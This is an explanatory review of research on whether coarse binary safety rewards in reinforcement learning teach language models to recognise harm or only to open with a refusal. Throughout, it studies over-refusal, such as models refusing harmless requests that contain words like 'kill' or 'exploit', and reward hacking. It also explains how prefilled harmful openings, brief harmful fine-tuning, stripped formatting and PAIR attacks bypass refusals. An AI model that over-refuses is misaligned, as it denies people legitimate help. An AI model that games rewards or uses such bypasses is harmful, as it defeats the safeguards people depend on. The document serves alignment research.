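# Whether coarse binary safety rewards teach language models to recognise harm or only to refuse

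## Safety rewards, their labels, and three tests of understanding harm

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Before releasing one as an assistant, developers train it further so that it declines to help with crimes, weapons and other kinds of harm. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, each response is scored, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Human raters used to supply most of the scores, but automated judges increasingly do. The judge is either a general language model or a guard model, which is a classifier built for content moderation. In the simplest arrangement, the judge labels each whole response safe or unsafe, and the algorithm turns that label into a reward of 1 or 0.

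A model trained on this binary safety reward usually learns to refuse harmful requests. It may have learned to tell them from harmless ones or only to produce the wording of a refusal, and either can earn the same reward.

### From a prompt to an update

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) divides the training loop into sampling, scoring, normalisation and update. Suppose the prompt asks how to break into someone's house. The model writes several responses, say eight, which differ because the program picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. The judge scores every response. The algorithm then compares each score with the group's average and adjusts the model's weights so that responses above the average become more likely and those below it less likely.

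A widely used algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, with which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained its reasoning models. GRPO gives each response an "advantage":

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

Here rᵢ is the reward of response i, r̄ is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts six of eight responses, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of +0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. The advantage does not depend on why a response was acceptable. A curt refusal, a refusal with advice on home security and a harmless general answer about locks all get +0.58, and GRPO applies that figure to every token of the response.

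When all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the comparison contributes nothing to the update. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of G responses is mixed, containing both safe and harmful responses, as 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G, where p is the model's chance of producing a safe response to that prompt. With eight responses, 99% of groups are mixed when p is 0.5, but only about 8% are when p is 0.99. Chen and colleagues point out that the algorithm does not distinguish a group of eight safe responses from a group of eight harmful ones. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Llama-3.1-8B for 300 steps, each with eight responses to each of 32 prompts. Under a binary reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts provided no training signal. In such a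 run, the model learns about harmful requests from the few on which its behaviour still varies.

### Coarse, noisy and cheap

A safe/unsafe label can be coarse, wrong or cheap, and these properties are largely unrelated, though complaints about such labels tend to confuse them. Research on weakly supervised learning, which studies training on imperfect labels, has long distinguished them. In *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhou separates inexact labels, which are too coarse, from inaccurate ones, which are wrong, and gives the cost of labelling as the reason for accepting either. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) still use the same division in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, and *From Weakly Supervised Learning to Biquality Learning* (2020) treats inaccuracy and inexactness as separate axes, so a label can be bad on one and faultless on the other.

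A coarse label groups different kinds of cases together. Zhou's example is a molecule that can take many shapes. Chemists know whether the molecule works as a drug but not which shape makes it work, so one label covers all the shapes. A single safety label on a 300-token response is coarse in the same way, because it doesn't identify the sentence that made the response safe or unsafe. It also groups refusals with helpful safe answers. The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) has three labels, Safe, Controversial and Unsafe. When its developers used it as a binary reward, they scored both Controversial and Unsafe as 0, which removed the distinction between them without making any label false.

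A label is noisy when the judge wrongly accepts a harmful response (missed harm) or rejects a safe one (a false alarm). These errors are random if they don't depend on what the response contains. Systematic errors follow some feature of the response, as when a judge passes anything that opens with an apology, and only these give the model a pattern to learn.

The price of a label is a poor guide to whether it is noisy or coarse. *Strength from Weakness* (2020) notes that coarse labels are often easier to collect and that more knowledgeable labellers usually charge more. But Lee and colleagues paid only roughly two US dollars in judge calls for a typical run of 76,800 responses. Their two human annotators, who labelled 200 responses under written guidelines, reached an agreement of only 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample was stratified by the verdicts of two automated judges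 and included contested cases, so the figure does not describe human labelling in general, but it does show that expensive labels can be noisy. An expensive label can also be coarse, even if it is always correct.

### Three tests

"Understanding harm" is vague, and researchers have made it testable in at least three ways.

The look-alike test asks whether a model's refusals separate harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) gives "How can I kill a Python process?" as an example of a harmless query that can set off a refusal; the user only wants to stop a computer program. Counting refusals of harmful requests is not enough, because a model can raise that count by refusing more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, therefore borrow a measure from signal detection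 theory, the discrimination index:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests that it refuses, and z converts a share into the matching point on a standard normal curve. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures willingness to refuse, and a lower c means more refusals. A model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests has a d′ of 2.56. If further training raises these figures to 97% and 25%, the safety score improves but d′ is still 2.56, and only the criterion changes, from 0 to −0.60. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, researchers first move the shares away from these values. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds half a refusal to each count and one request to each total. With that correction, a model that refuses every request in two sets of equal size has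 a d′ of zero.

Across 13 models, Gupta and Tanwisuth found that the instructions a developer places before the user's message shifted the criterion far more than d′, which shows that the two can change separately. However, d′ depends on which harmless requests the tester chose, and recipe and travel questions will inflate almost any model's score.

The prefill test measures whether a model stays safe when its response does not begin with a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the researchers supply the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. Ordinary reward training seldom develops this ability, because the judge scores only responses that the model itself wrote. Once the model nearly always opens with "I cannot", it almost never produces a harmful opening, so, as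 Qi and colleagues argue, it receives hardly any penalty for how it would continue from one.

The representation test checks whether a model has an internal representation of harm and whether that representation drives its behaviour. Researchers can test the first part with a probe, a simple classifier that reads harmfulness off the model's internal activations. To test the second, they have to alter the activations and see whether behaviour changes. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows why both parts matter. Deleting one direction from the activations of the open model OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but hardly changed its score on moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75).

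A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. If it separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, but only through its choice of opening words, it will have a high d′ and still comply when the opening is prefilled. A model that breaks off and apologises whatever the request and however the response began will resist any prefill but have a d′ of zero. A model may also represent harm correctly but refuse harmless look-alikes, because a second representation that responds to violent vocabulary also drives its refusals. A high d′ reveals little about a model's internal representations, since it could result from any cue that happened to accompany harm in the test set, such as the phrasing habits of whoever wrote the harmful items.

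### Three policies, four kinds of prompt

Even when every label is correct, a reward can leave much of what a model learns undetermined. For example, one policy might refuse everything, a second might refuse whenever the prompt contains alarming words, and a third might refuse when the request is actually harmful. A judge that never errs gives 1 for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, and 0 otherwise.

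| Kind of prompt | Example | Refuse everything | Refuse on alarming words | Refuse on actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming words | "How do I build a bomb?" | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, no alarming words | "How do I bake bread?" | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmless, alarming words | "How can I kill a Python process?" | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Harmful, no alarming words | "How do I get my grandmother to sign over her house without reading the papers?" | 1 | 0 | 1 |

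If developers train only on openly harmful prompts, all three policies receive the full reward, so it does not favour any of them. Adding plainly harmless prompts eliminates blanket refusal, but the policy that reacts to words still scores the same as the one that reacts to harm. Only the bottom two rows separate them. Both rows are needed, because a policy that refuses only requests that are harmful and also sound alarming would score 1 on everything except the question about the grandmother.

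What d′ can show depends on the same prompts. With 100 prompts of each kind, the alarming-words policy has a d′ of 5.16 on the top two rows, −5.16 on the bottom two, and zero on all four together.

The table's judge is more demanding than many real ones, since it marks down a refusal of a harmless request. A judge that checked only whether the response was safe would accept every refusal, and the column for refusing everything would contain only 1s. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes training the small model Qwen3-4B with a reward of this kind. The training used harmful prompts alone and gave a reward of 1 whenever Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe. In tests with the model's reasoning mode switched off, the share of responses that a different guard model judged safe rose from 64.7% to 100%, and the refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set held 2,000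 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones. If the refusal rate covers both, the model must have refused at least 130 of the benign prompts.

Developers know how to counter blanket refusal. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) mixes harmless and ambiguous prompts into the training and rewards the model for completing them. Lee and colleagues drew 40% of their prompts from harmful requests, 30% from borderline ones and 30% from general instructions, and penalised the model for refusing the borderline requests and general instructions.

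Refusal triggered by alarming words is harder to remove, and it also occurs in real models. *XSTest* (2023), a test suite of safe prompts that superficially resemble unsafe ones, traced false refusals to "lexical overfitting". *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition and found that models refused 30.5% of requests containing terms such as "exploit" or "payload", but 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Every request was legitimate, so the gap is evidence of false refusals like the one in the Python example, but it doesn't show how the same models treat a harmful request in mild language.

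In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern during reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the reward rose quickly as the model's safe behaviour came to depend on the fixed formatting around the user's message. From step 40 to step 100, the reward was near its maximum but refusals of harmless requests kept rising, which they interpreted as a shift towards sensitive vocabulary. The learning signal then faded, which the GRPO formula explains. A policy that reacts to words scores 1 on every response to the prompts in the top two rows, so all its advantages are zero and training does not push it towards reacting to harm.

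The prompts that would break the tie are also prone to labelling errors. *Paved with True Intents* (2026) analysed the mistakes of a classifier that sorts prompts into harmful and safe. On two test sets, 64% and 69% of its errors were harmful prompts marked safe, often because of a misleading cover story. On a third set, many of the errors were harmless prompts marked harmful because of their keywords. A developer who adds the bottom two rows to the training mix therefore also adds some of the least reliable labels.

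There are three main views of what training with coarse safety rewards achieves. The first, which draws on the work of Qi and colleagues, is that it teaches a model little beyond the opening words of a refusal, which is called shallow alignment. The second is that the model already knows a good deal about harm from its original training on text, and a coarse reward is enough to bring this knowledge out. The third, based on the analysis by Rad and colleagues, is that the result depends on the kinds of errors in the labels, as summarised by Youden's index, which is the share of good responses a judge accepts minus the share of bad responses it accepts.

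## The view that coarse rewards teach an opening refusal

On the shallow-alignment view, a model learns to open with a refusal, and the rest of the response follows from its general tendency to continue a text. Such a model would earn the full reward on nearly every harmful prompt without having learned to stop a harmful answer it had already started.

### What a few opening words can do

The idea goes back to Qi and colleagues, who worked with open models from 2024 and earlier. They gave two chat models 330 harmful instructions. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable".

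They then tested base models, which had learned to predict text but had received no safety training, and supplied a refusal phrase as the first words of each response. Without a supplied phrase, the Llama base model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. Starting the response with "I cannot" lowered the figure to 16.4%, and "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered it to 2.1%. The longer phrase lowered the Gemma base model's figure from 85.4% to 1.0%. This happens because text that begins with a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model learns that pattern from its training text. Training that only made such openings more likely could therefore make a base model look about as safe as a chat model.

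Qi and colleagues tested whether models learn this shortcut in training. They ran the chat and base versions over the same harmful answers, which another model had written, and at each position measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next token. KL divergence is zero when the predictions agree and grows as they differ more. It was far larger over the first few tokens than later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model predicted much the same continuation as the base model, which had no safety training.

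The chat models' behaviour also fits this view. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text grew longer. Six further training steps on harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

### Continuations that the model never samples

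Reinforcement learning would not easily correct this because, as Qi and colleagues point out, a model that nearly always refuses rarely writes the openings from which it would need to recover. Suppose that by some point in training, only one in a thousand responses to harmful prompts begins with anything but a refusal. The run by Lee and colleagues had 76,800 responses, about 40% of them to harmful prompts, so at that rate it would contain about 31 such openings. GRPO would penalise each one that led to a harmful answer, but it applies the penalty to the opening as well as to what follows, so these openings would become even rarer and the model would get almost no practice at recovering from them.

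Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, has a similar gap for a different reason. People who write examples of safe behaviour do not naturally write a response that starts giving harmful instructions and then stops.

### Why the gradient fades once harm is decided

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, derives the concentration on early tokens mathematically. Let Harm(y) be a score from 0 to 1 for a complete response y, so that a binary safety reward is 1 − Harm(y). Training lowers the expected value of this score, subject to a penalty for moving far from the base model. After t tokens, the expected harm is

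hₜ = E[Harm(y) | y₁, …, yₜ]

where the average runs over all the ways in which the model might continue. Each new token changes this expectation by Δₜ = hₜ − hₜ₋₁. The average change is zero, because hₜ₋₁ already takes every possible next token into account. Adding up the changes gives the final verdict:

Harm(y) = E[Harm] + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

The next ingredient is the score function, sₜ = ∇ log P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), which is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make token t more likely. A standard identity states that the gradient of expected harm equals the average of Harm(y) multiplied by the sum of all the sₜ. Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of a change Δᵤ and a score sₜ, and most of these terms vanish. If u comes before t, Δᵤ is a constant by the time the model picks token t, and sₜ averages to zero. If u comes after t, Δᵤ averages to zero whatever token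 t was. Only the pairs with u = t remain:

∇E[Harm] = Σₜ E[Cov(hₜ, sₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

A position therefore contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm. Young uses the term "harm horizon" for the point after which the verdict can no longer change. Positions beyond it contribute nothing to the gradient, because hₜ is constant there and a constant has zero covariance with anything.

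Suppose a model answers a harmful prompt with three tokens. It opens with "Sure" 40% of the time and "Sorry" 60% of the time. After "Sorry" the response is always safe. After "Sure" the model writes "here" with probability 0.75, which leads to a harmful answer, or "but" with probability 0.25, which leads to a refusal. The third token affects only the wording. Suppose also that each choice is controlled by a single logit, the raw number that is converted into a probability. For two options with probabilities q and 1 − q, the covariance is q(1 − q) times the difference in expected harm between them. At the first token this is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.18. The second choice matters only if the model has written "Sure", so its contribution is 0.4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.075.

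| Token | Choice | Gradient with "Sure" at 40% | Gradient with "Sure" at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure" or "Sorry" | 0.18 | 0.0074 |
| 2 | After "Sure": "here" or "but" | 0.075 | 0.0019 |
| 3 | Wording only | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, training has almost eliminated "Sure". For simplicity, the example keeps the choice between "here" and "but" unchanged. The rate of harmful responses has fallen from 30% to 0.75%, but anyone who supplies "Sure" will still get a harmful answer three times in four, and the gradient that would correct this is now 40 times smaller. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which makes the penalty about three times larger when one response in eight is harmful, but it cannot penalise a response that the model never writes.

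The zero for the third token may seem to conflict with GRPO's practice of applying one advantage to every token. In any single response, the third token does receive a push. But the advantage is the same whichever wording the model chose, so over many responses the pushes cancel. (The cancellation is only approximate in practice, since GRPO also adjusts for response length and clips large changes.)

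The table shows two separate causes of weak training. The wording token gets no gradient because nothing the model writes there can change the verdict, which is the case the zero-gradient theorem covers. The choice between "here" and "but" gets little gradient because the model rarely reaches it. Failure on the prefill test has the second cause, since a model that broke off after a supplied "Sure" would still earn a safe verdict, so harm is not yet decided at that point. The theorem can explain this failure only when combined with the sampling argument of Qi and colleagues, which enters Young's formula through the average over earlier tokens.

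The theorem also doesn't determine how early the horizon comes. Young measures each position's influence by Iₜ = E[Δₜ²], and these values sum over the response to the total variance of harm. In the example, the total is 0.21, with 0.135 from the first token and 0.075 from the second. The size of the gradient at a position is at most proportional to the square root of Iₜ, so it fades gradually where the verdict is nearly settled. In the base-model experiment, a single refusal phrase lowered the expected harm from 0.69 to 0.02, which gives a rough idea of the scale in real models.

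The derivation does not require a binary score. A judge that graded harm to three decimal places would produce the same horizon if the opening determined the grade. Later tokens matter when they affect the score, for example when a judge gives extra credit for useful advice after a refusal. The theorem thus supports a claim about rewards that depend only on how a response begins, and a coarse safety label is one common example.

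### What happens to the later tokens

A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, so training that targets the first token also changes later ones. Young accepts this but proves that changes beyond the horizon are uncorrelated with harm. The trained model should therefore differ from its base version late in a response but be no more likely to recover from a harmful start.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that bears on that prediction. For Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the trained and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later. The researchers then generated responses while amplifying the difference between the two models at each position. After a harmful opening of four tokens, the rate of harmful continuations dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%, with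 little change in performance on general benchmarks. Amplifying the late differences should not have had this effect if they had nothing to do with harm. However, four tokens is a short opening, so the verdict may still have been undecided at the positions that mattered.

Training a model to refuse at any point in a response would not show whether it understands harm, either. Young proposes adding a penalty when a model partway through a harmful response fails to produce a recovery token such as "Sorry". Qi and colleagues trained on examples that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. Both methods train directly for the prefill test, which a model can also pass by apologising indiscriminately.

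### Early-token concentration without a reward

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion for training without a harm score. They analyse supervised fine-tuning and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. They start from the premise that a base model, given the beginning of a refusal, can already predict the rest with confidence.

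In supervised fine-tuning, the loss pushes up the logit of each target token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model already assigns to it. If a base model gives an opening "I" a probability of 5%, the push is 0.95. If it gives "request" a probability of 98% after "I cannot fulfill your", the push is 0.02. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the opening, because the model already predicts the rest of the refusal well. DPO also trains on the harmful response in each pair, but the base model continues that response confidently too.

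The formal argument assumes that, past some position, the base model gives every target token a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of its predictions to its parameters is then below C√(2ε), where C limits how fast the logits can change. Lyu and colleagues show that this sensitivity remains small over a fixed number of sufficiently small training steps. They also measured the probabilities on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions but settled at around 0.5. At that level the bound is too loose to rule anything out, and the training pressure on a target token is still half its maximum. Lyu and colleagues therefore treat the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption, which makes a gradual decline in training pressure plausible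 but not a cut-off.

Bach and colleagues claim more broadly that gradients concentrate on early tokens under supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. They reason that early tokens influence every later prediction and depend on shorter chains of computation. However, the loss function they give is for predicting a given text. Reinforcement learning weights each token by a reward, and in Young's derivation a late token's gradient vanishes only when the token can no longer change that reward. The claim about reinforcement learning therefore needs a separate argument.

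### Punctuation and other format tokens

Some evidence suggests that preference training affects format more than content. Wen, Yang and colleagues (*OOD-MMSafe*, 2026) tested multimodal models, which take images as well as text, on 455 pairs of an innocent-sounding question and a picture. In each pair, an unguarded answer could lead to harm that the question does not mention. They trained three models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and examined which tokens' probabilities shifted most. In Qwen3-VL, the strongest of the three, punctuation made up 56.1% of the most-shifted tokens. When they put a written safety policy in the prompt instead of using DPO, content words and modifiers accounted for 36.4% of the shift.

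Qwen3-VL-4B's behaviour fits this reading. It failed to identify the hazard in 67.5% of cases before preference training and in 69.0% or 78.7% afterwards, depending on the preference dataset. With the written policy it failed in 16.7%, so the model could recognise many hazards that preference training had not led it to mention.

Bach and colleagues likewise found that the tokens a base model favours more than its safety-trained counterpart does are mostly punctuation, formatting and common words. Finding such tokens does not show that training was incomplete, because any two probability distributions that differ must each favour some tokens. They also compared models from different releases, a Llama-3.1 base model and a Llama-3 chat model. In either paper, a count of punctuation marks shows what kind of token changed, but not that the change was confined to the opening.

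### A first token can depend on the whole prompt

Training that acts only on the first few response tokens could still teach a model to recognise harm. A transformer processes the entire prompt through all its layers before it produces its first response token, and the gradient at that token reaches the parameters that did the processing. A guard model may likewise output only one word, but that does not mean it has ignored the text it classifies.

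Young's theorem describes where training pressure falls within a response to a fixed prompt, so it does not cover what the model learns from comparing prompts. Suppose the three-token example also includes a harmless prompt, for which the judge gives 0 to "Sorry" and 1 to "Sure". The first-token gradient is 0.4 × 0.6 × (0 − 1) = −0.24, compared with +0.18 for the harmful prompt. Training now favours "Sorry" on the harmful prompt and "Sure" on the harmless one, and the model can learn both only by using something in the prompts that distinguishes them. All of this pressure acts on the first token. If the judge instead accepts every refusal, the gradient on the harmless prompt either favours "Sorry" or is zero, and training does not push the model to distinguish the two prompts.

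The model may still use crude cues to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Liu and colleagues removed the standard formatting around users' messages without changing the requests. On harmful requests from real conversations, the share that a GRPO-trained Qwen3-4B handled safely fell from 98.7% to 72.2%. The model's refusals had come to depend partly on formatting, which has nothing to do with harm. This is also a shortcut, but it concerns which features of the prompt the model relies on, while shallow alignment concerns which part of the response training changes, and a model can have either problem without the other.

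Better training prompts can weaken this shortcut even when the training signal acts mainly on the opening of a response. When Liu and colleagues added harmless prompts containing the same sensitive words, a 7B model's rate of refusing harmless requests fell from 74.3% to 28.7%, and it still handled 98.4% of harmful requests safely. Per-token divergence cannot show whether models trained this way can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that closely resemble them, or whether they represent harm separately from refusal.

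### Evidence from reinforcement learning itself

Most of the measurements behind the shallow-alignment view come from training that did not use coarse binary rewards. Qi and colleagues examined chat models from a generation that developers typically trained with a mix of supervised and preference-based methods, so their divergence curves cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They argue the point about unsampled continuations but do not test it in a separate experiment. Young analyses the relevant kind of objective but reports no training runs. The analysis by Lyu and colleagues and the token counts from Wen and colleagues concern supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

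*Beyond SFT* (2025) gives some reason to expect supervised safety training and reinforcement learning to differ. It found that reinforcement learning generalised better and that the benefit of supervised training varied widely with the model family (one Granite model's safety score rose by only 0.02). The results on prompt formatting are less clear-cut. In the three models that Liu and colleagues tested, removing the formatting lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 6.5, 11.7 and 13.5 percentage points in the GRPO-trained versions, and by 12.8, 7.6 and 15.8 points in the supervised versions. The drop was smaller with reinforcement learning in the first and third models but larger in the second.

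Wen and colleagues also trained models with an outcome-only reward, which scores the complete response. As the shallow view would predict, responses grew shorter and less varied, which the researchers interpret as a drift towards rigid templates. Yet the same training reduced Qwen3-VL-4B's failures to identify hazards from 67.5% to 28.0%. A stock refusal could hardly achieve this, because the measure tests whether the response recognises the particular danger, so the model had learned more than an opening phrase. The improvement cannot all be attributed to the reward, however, since training began from a model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning and some of the training examples came from the same pipeline as the test.

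Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SAVeR²* that a single coarse score for a model's reasoning and answer together encourages overfitting and reward hacking, where the model raises its score without becoming safer. They first fine-tuned their models on responses that assess the request, justify a judgement, refuse and offer an alternative. They then trained the models using GRPO, with separate rewards for safety reasoning, the absence of harmful content, consistency between reasoning and answer, and usefulness. Several of these rewards depend on later tokens, so Young's formula predicts training pressure that reaches further into the response. The resulting models were safer and refused fewer harmless requests than models trained with earlier methods. But the method changes several things at once, including the starting model and the reward, so the comparison cannot show how far into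 a response the training pressure from a coarse reward would reach.

### Moving the decision ahead of the answer

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, accept that a short span near the start of a response controls the rest, and try to make good use of it. Their model first writes an assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, then its reply. They trained it with GRPO on equal numbers of harmless conversations and conversations in which a harmful aim emerges over several turns. One version uses a very coarse reward, which is 1 if the written decision matches the known nature of the conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

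The trained model diverged from an untrained one using the same format across the assessment, rather than mainly in the first few tokens. The divergence peaked near the decision and then faded as the reply proceeded. This pattern fits Young's account well, because the decision largely determines the verdict and the tokens before it can still influence the decision. The effect of coarse reinforcement learning was again concentrated, but in a passage that discusses the user's intent.

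For Llama-3.1-8B, the average rate of safe responses on five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 66.3% with the format alone to 90.4% after training. Three of the sets used kinds of attack absent from the training data. Ma and colleagues also restricted the gradient to the tokens up to the decision, so the reply itself received no training. The model became more robust, though it refused somewhat more harmless requests. Training the early tokens can therefore produce safe behaviour that carries over to unfamiliar cases, which would be hard to explain if it taught only a fixed phrase.

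The written assessment's contribution is less certain. In a version that used an external judge for the reward, removing the decision line reduced safety the most, and left the model less safe against human-written attacks than it was before training. Removing the assessment reduced safety much less and mainly made the model refuse more harmless requests. The decision token apparently draws much of its information directly from the conversation, and the assessment helps set the boundary between refusing and answering. The decision also remains a single point of control, since Ma and colleagues could make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting it.

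The improvement in safety came partly from refusing more often. With the rule-based reward, refusals of harmless prompts in XSTest rose from 8.0% to 20.4%. If safe responses to the attacks count as refusals, training made the model somewhat better at telling harmful items from harmless ones (d′ rose from about 1.8 to 2.1) and considerably more willing to refuse (the criterion fell from 0.49 to −0.24). These estimates are rough because the harmful items are long conversations and the harmless ones are single prompts.

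## The view that the model already knows harm and needs only a coarse signal

When Wen and colleagues put a written safety policy in the prompt, Qwen3-VL-4B recognised many hazards that it otherwise overlooked. It had the relevant knowledge but was not using it. The elicitation view generalises from cases like this. It holds that a model learns what harm is during pretraining, its initial training on text, and that a safety reward only has to make the model act on that knowledge.

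### How a label can teach more than it contains

In *AlphaAlign*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that models acquire a "latent safety understanding" because so much of their training text deals with danger and wrongdoing. They say conventional safety training fails to use this understanding, and that reinforcement learning can bring it out using only a label that marks each prompt as harmful or harmless.

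The argument is a special case of the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) quotes a version of the hypothesis in which a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and later training teaches it which formats to use. People who think safety training is shallow can accept this, but they disagree with the elicitation view about whether later training selects the model's concept of harm or just the format of a refusal.

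A binary label carries at most one bit of information, but a learner that already has a set of candidate rules needs labels only to distinguish the right rule from the others, not to describe it. If it has 1,024 candidates, ten yes/no answers are enough, provided each answer eliminates half of those remaining.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured how little information can be enough. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach a target score δ:

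C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or a small change to the weights. On grade-school mathematics problems, their pretrained models first scored between 2.6% and 29.6%, and a program of 4,358 bits brought the largest, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The 76,800 verdicts in the run by Lee and colleagues could carry up to 76,800 bits, so a binary reward does not obviously carry too little information. However, the researchers built their programs from worked examples, and reinforcement learning may use its bits much less efficiently. They tested mathematics, translation and instruction following but not safety. Some of the knowledge also required a much longer program, since the mathematics score of the smaller SmolLM3 levelled off only at about 6 gigabytes.

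### Weak teachers and salient concepts

Labels can also be worse than the model's own knowledge. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2, and the fine-tuned model outperformed GPT-2 on language benchmarks. They suggested that fine-tuning makes concepts from pretraining more "salient", meaning the model relies on them more readily. They also examined how much the stronger model copies the weaker one's mistakes, the main way this training can go wrong.

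Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for small neural networks. They represent each prompt and response as a list of d numbers, and the concept to be learned as an unknown direction in that space. Pretraining has narrowed the strong model's search to a subspace with only s dimensions, but has not revealed the direction itself. The strong model can then find the direction from a weak model's scores using about s^(3/2) examples, however large d is. The weak model needed about d^(p/2) · s^((p−2)/2) examples to learn the task, where p measures how well the signal is hidden. If d is 10,000, s is 100 and p is 4, the strong model needs roughly 1,000 examples and the weak model 10 billion, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

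The proof requires a teacher that is already nearly right, and it does not guarantee that the student will be more precise than the teacher's errors allow. The teacher's scores are also numerical, not binary. More importantly, Awano and Suzuki assume that the student's relevant neurons start in the correct subspace and that nearly all the training inputs lie in it. The equivalent assumption for safety training is that the reward leads the model to use its concept of harm rather than its habit of refusing, which is the point in dispute.

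### Training on prompt labels, or on no labels

Zhang and colleagues tested their claim with a simple reward. A model gains credit for refusing a prompt labelled harmful and loses the same amount for refusing one labelled harmless, and a text match determines whether it refused. The model also earns a small reward for following the required layout, in which it writes a safety assessment before its answer. No reward depends on the content of the assessment.

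They first applied this reward to Qwen2.5-3B, a base model. During training, attacks succeeded less often and refusals of harmless requests kept falling. They then trained chat models with an added reward for helpful answers to harmless prompts. They tested these models with PAIR, an automated method that keeps rewriting a harmful request until the model complies. Its success rate against Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 67.7% to 4.6%, while the share of harmless look-alike requests that the model answered rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. Llama-3.2-3B also improved on both measures. Greater willingness to refuse could not produce both changes, so these two models must have become better at telling the requests apart. The larger Qwen2.5-7B also resisted attacks better, but it answered fewer of the harmless look-alikes (93.1%, down from 96.3%).

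Training took fewer than 200 steps, which suggests that the models were not learning about harm from scratch. But the intervention also included a prompt that told the model to evaluate the safety implications of each question before answering, which would draw its attention to harm before it received any reward. The reward penalised refusing harmless prompts, so the model could not score well by refusing everything, as it could under many binary safety rewards.

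Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) went further in *Safety Instincts* and used no safety labels. They noticed that chat models are more certain of their wording when they refuse a harmful request than when they comply. They measured this with entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours one next token and high when it spreads its probability over many. For Llama-3.1-8B, entropy averaged 0.48 per token in safe responses and 1.16 in harmful ones. They then trained the model using GRPO with negative entropy as the reward, which reinforced its most confident responses.

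Training on 15,000 unlabelled prompts raised the share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 84.3% to 99.1%. A random reward left the share almost unchanged at 85.2%, and a reward for high entropy lowered it to 72.1%. The reward that produced the improvement contained no information about harm, so the safe behaviour came from something already in the model.

The tendency that reinforcement learning amplifies could simply be a refusal habit. Shen and colleagues started from models that had already undergone safety training, and they attribute the low entropy to practice with a small set of refusal templates. Longer training also made a model refuse some harmless questions. Their experiment therefore shows that reinforcement learning can amplify an existing tendency with very little outside information, but not that the tendency depends on an understanding of harm.

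### Learning rules from danger warnings

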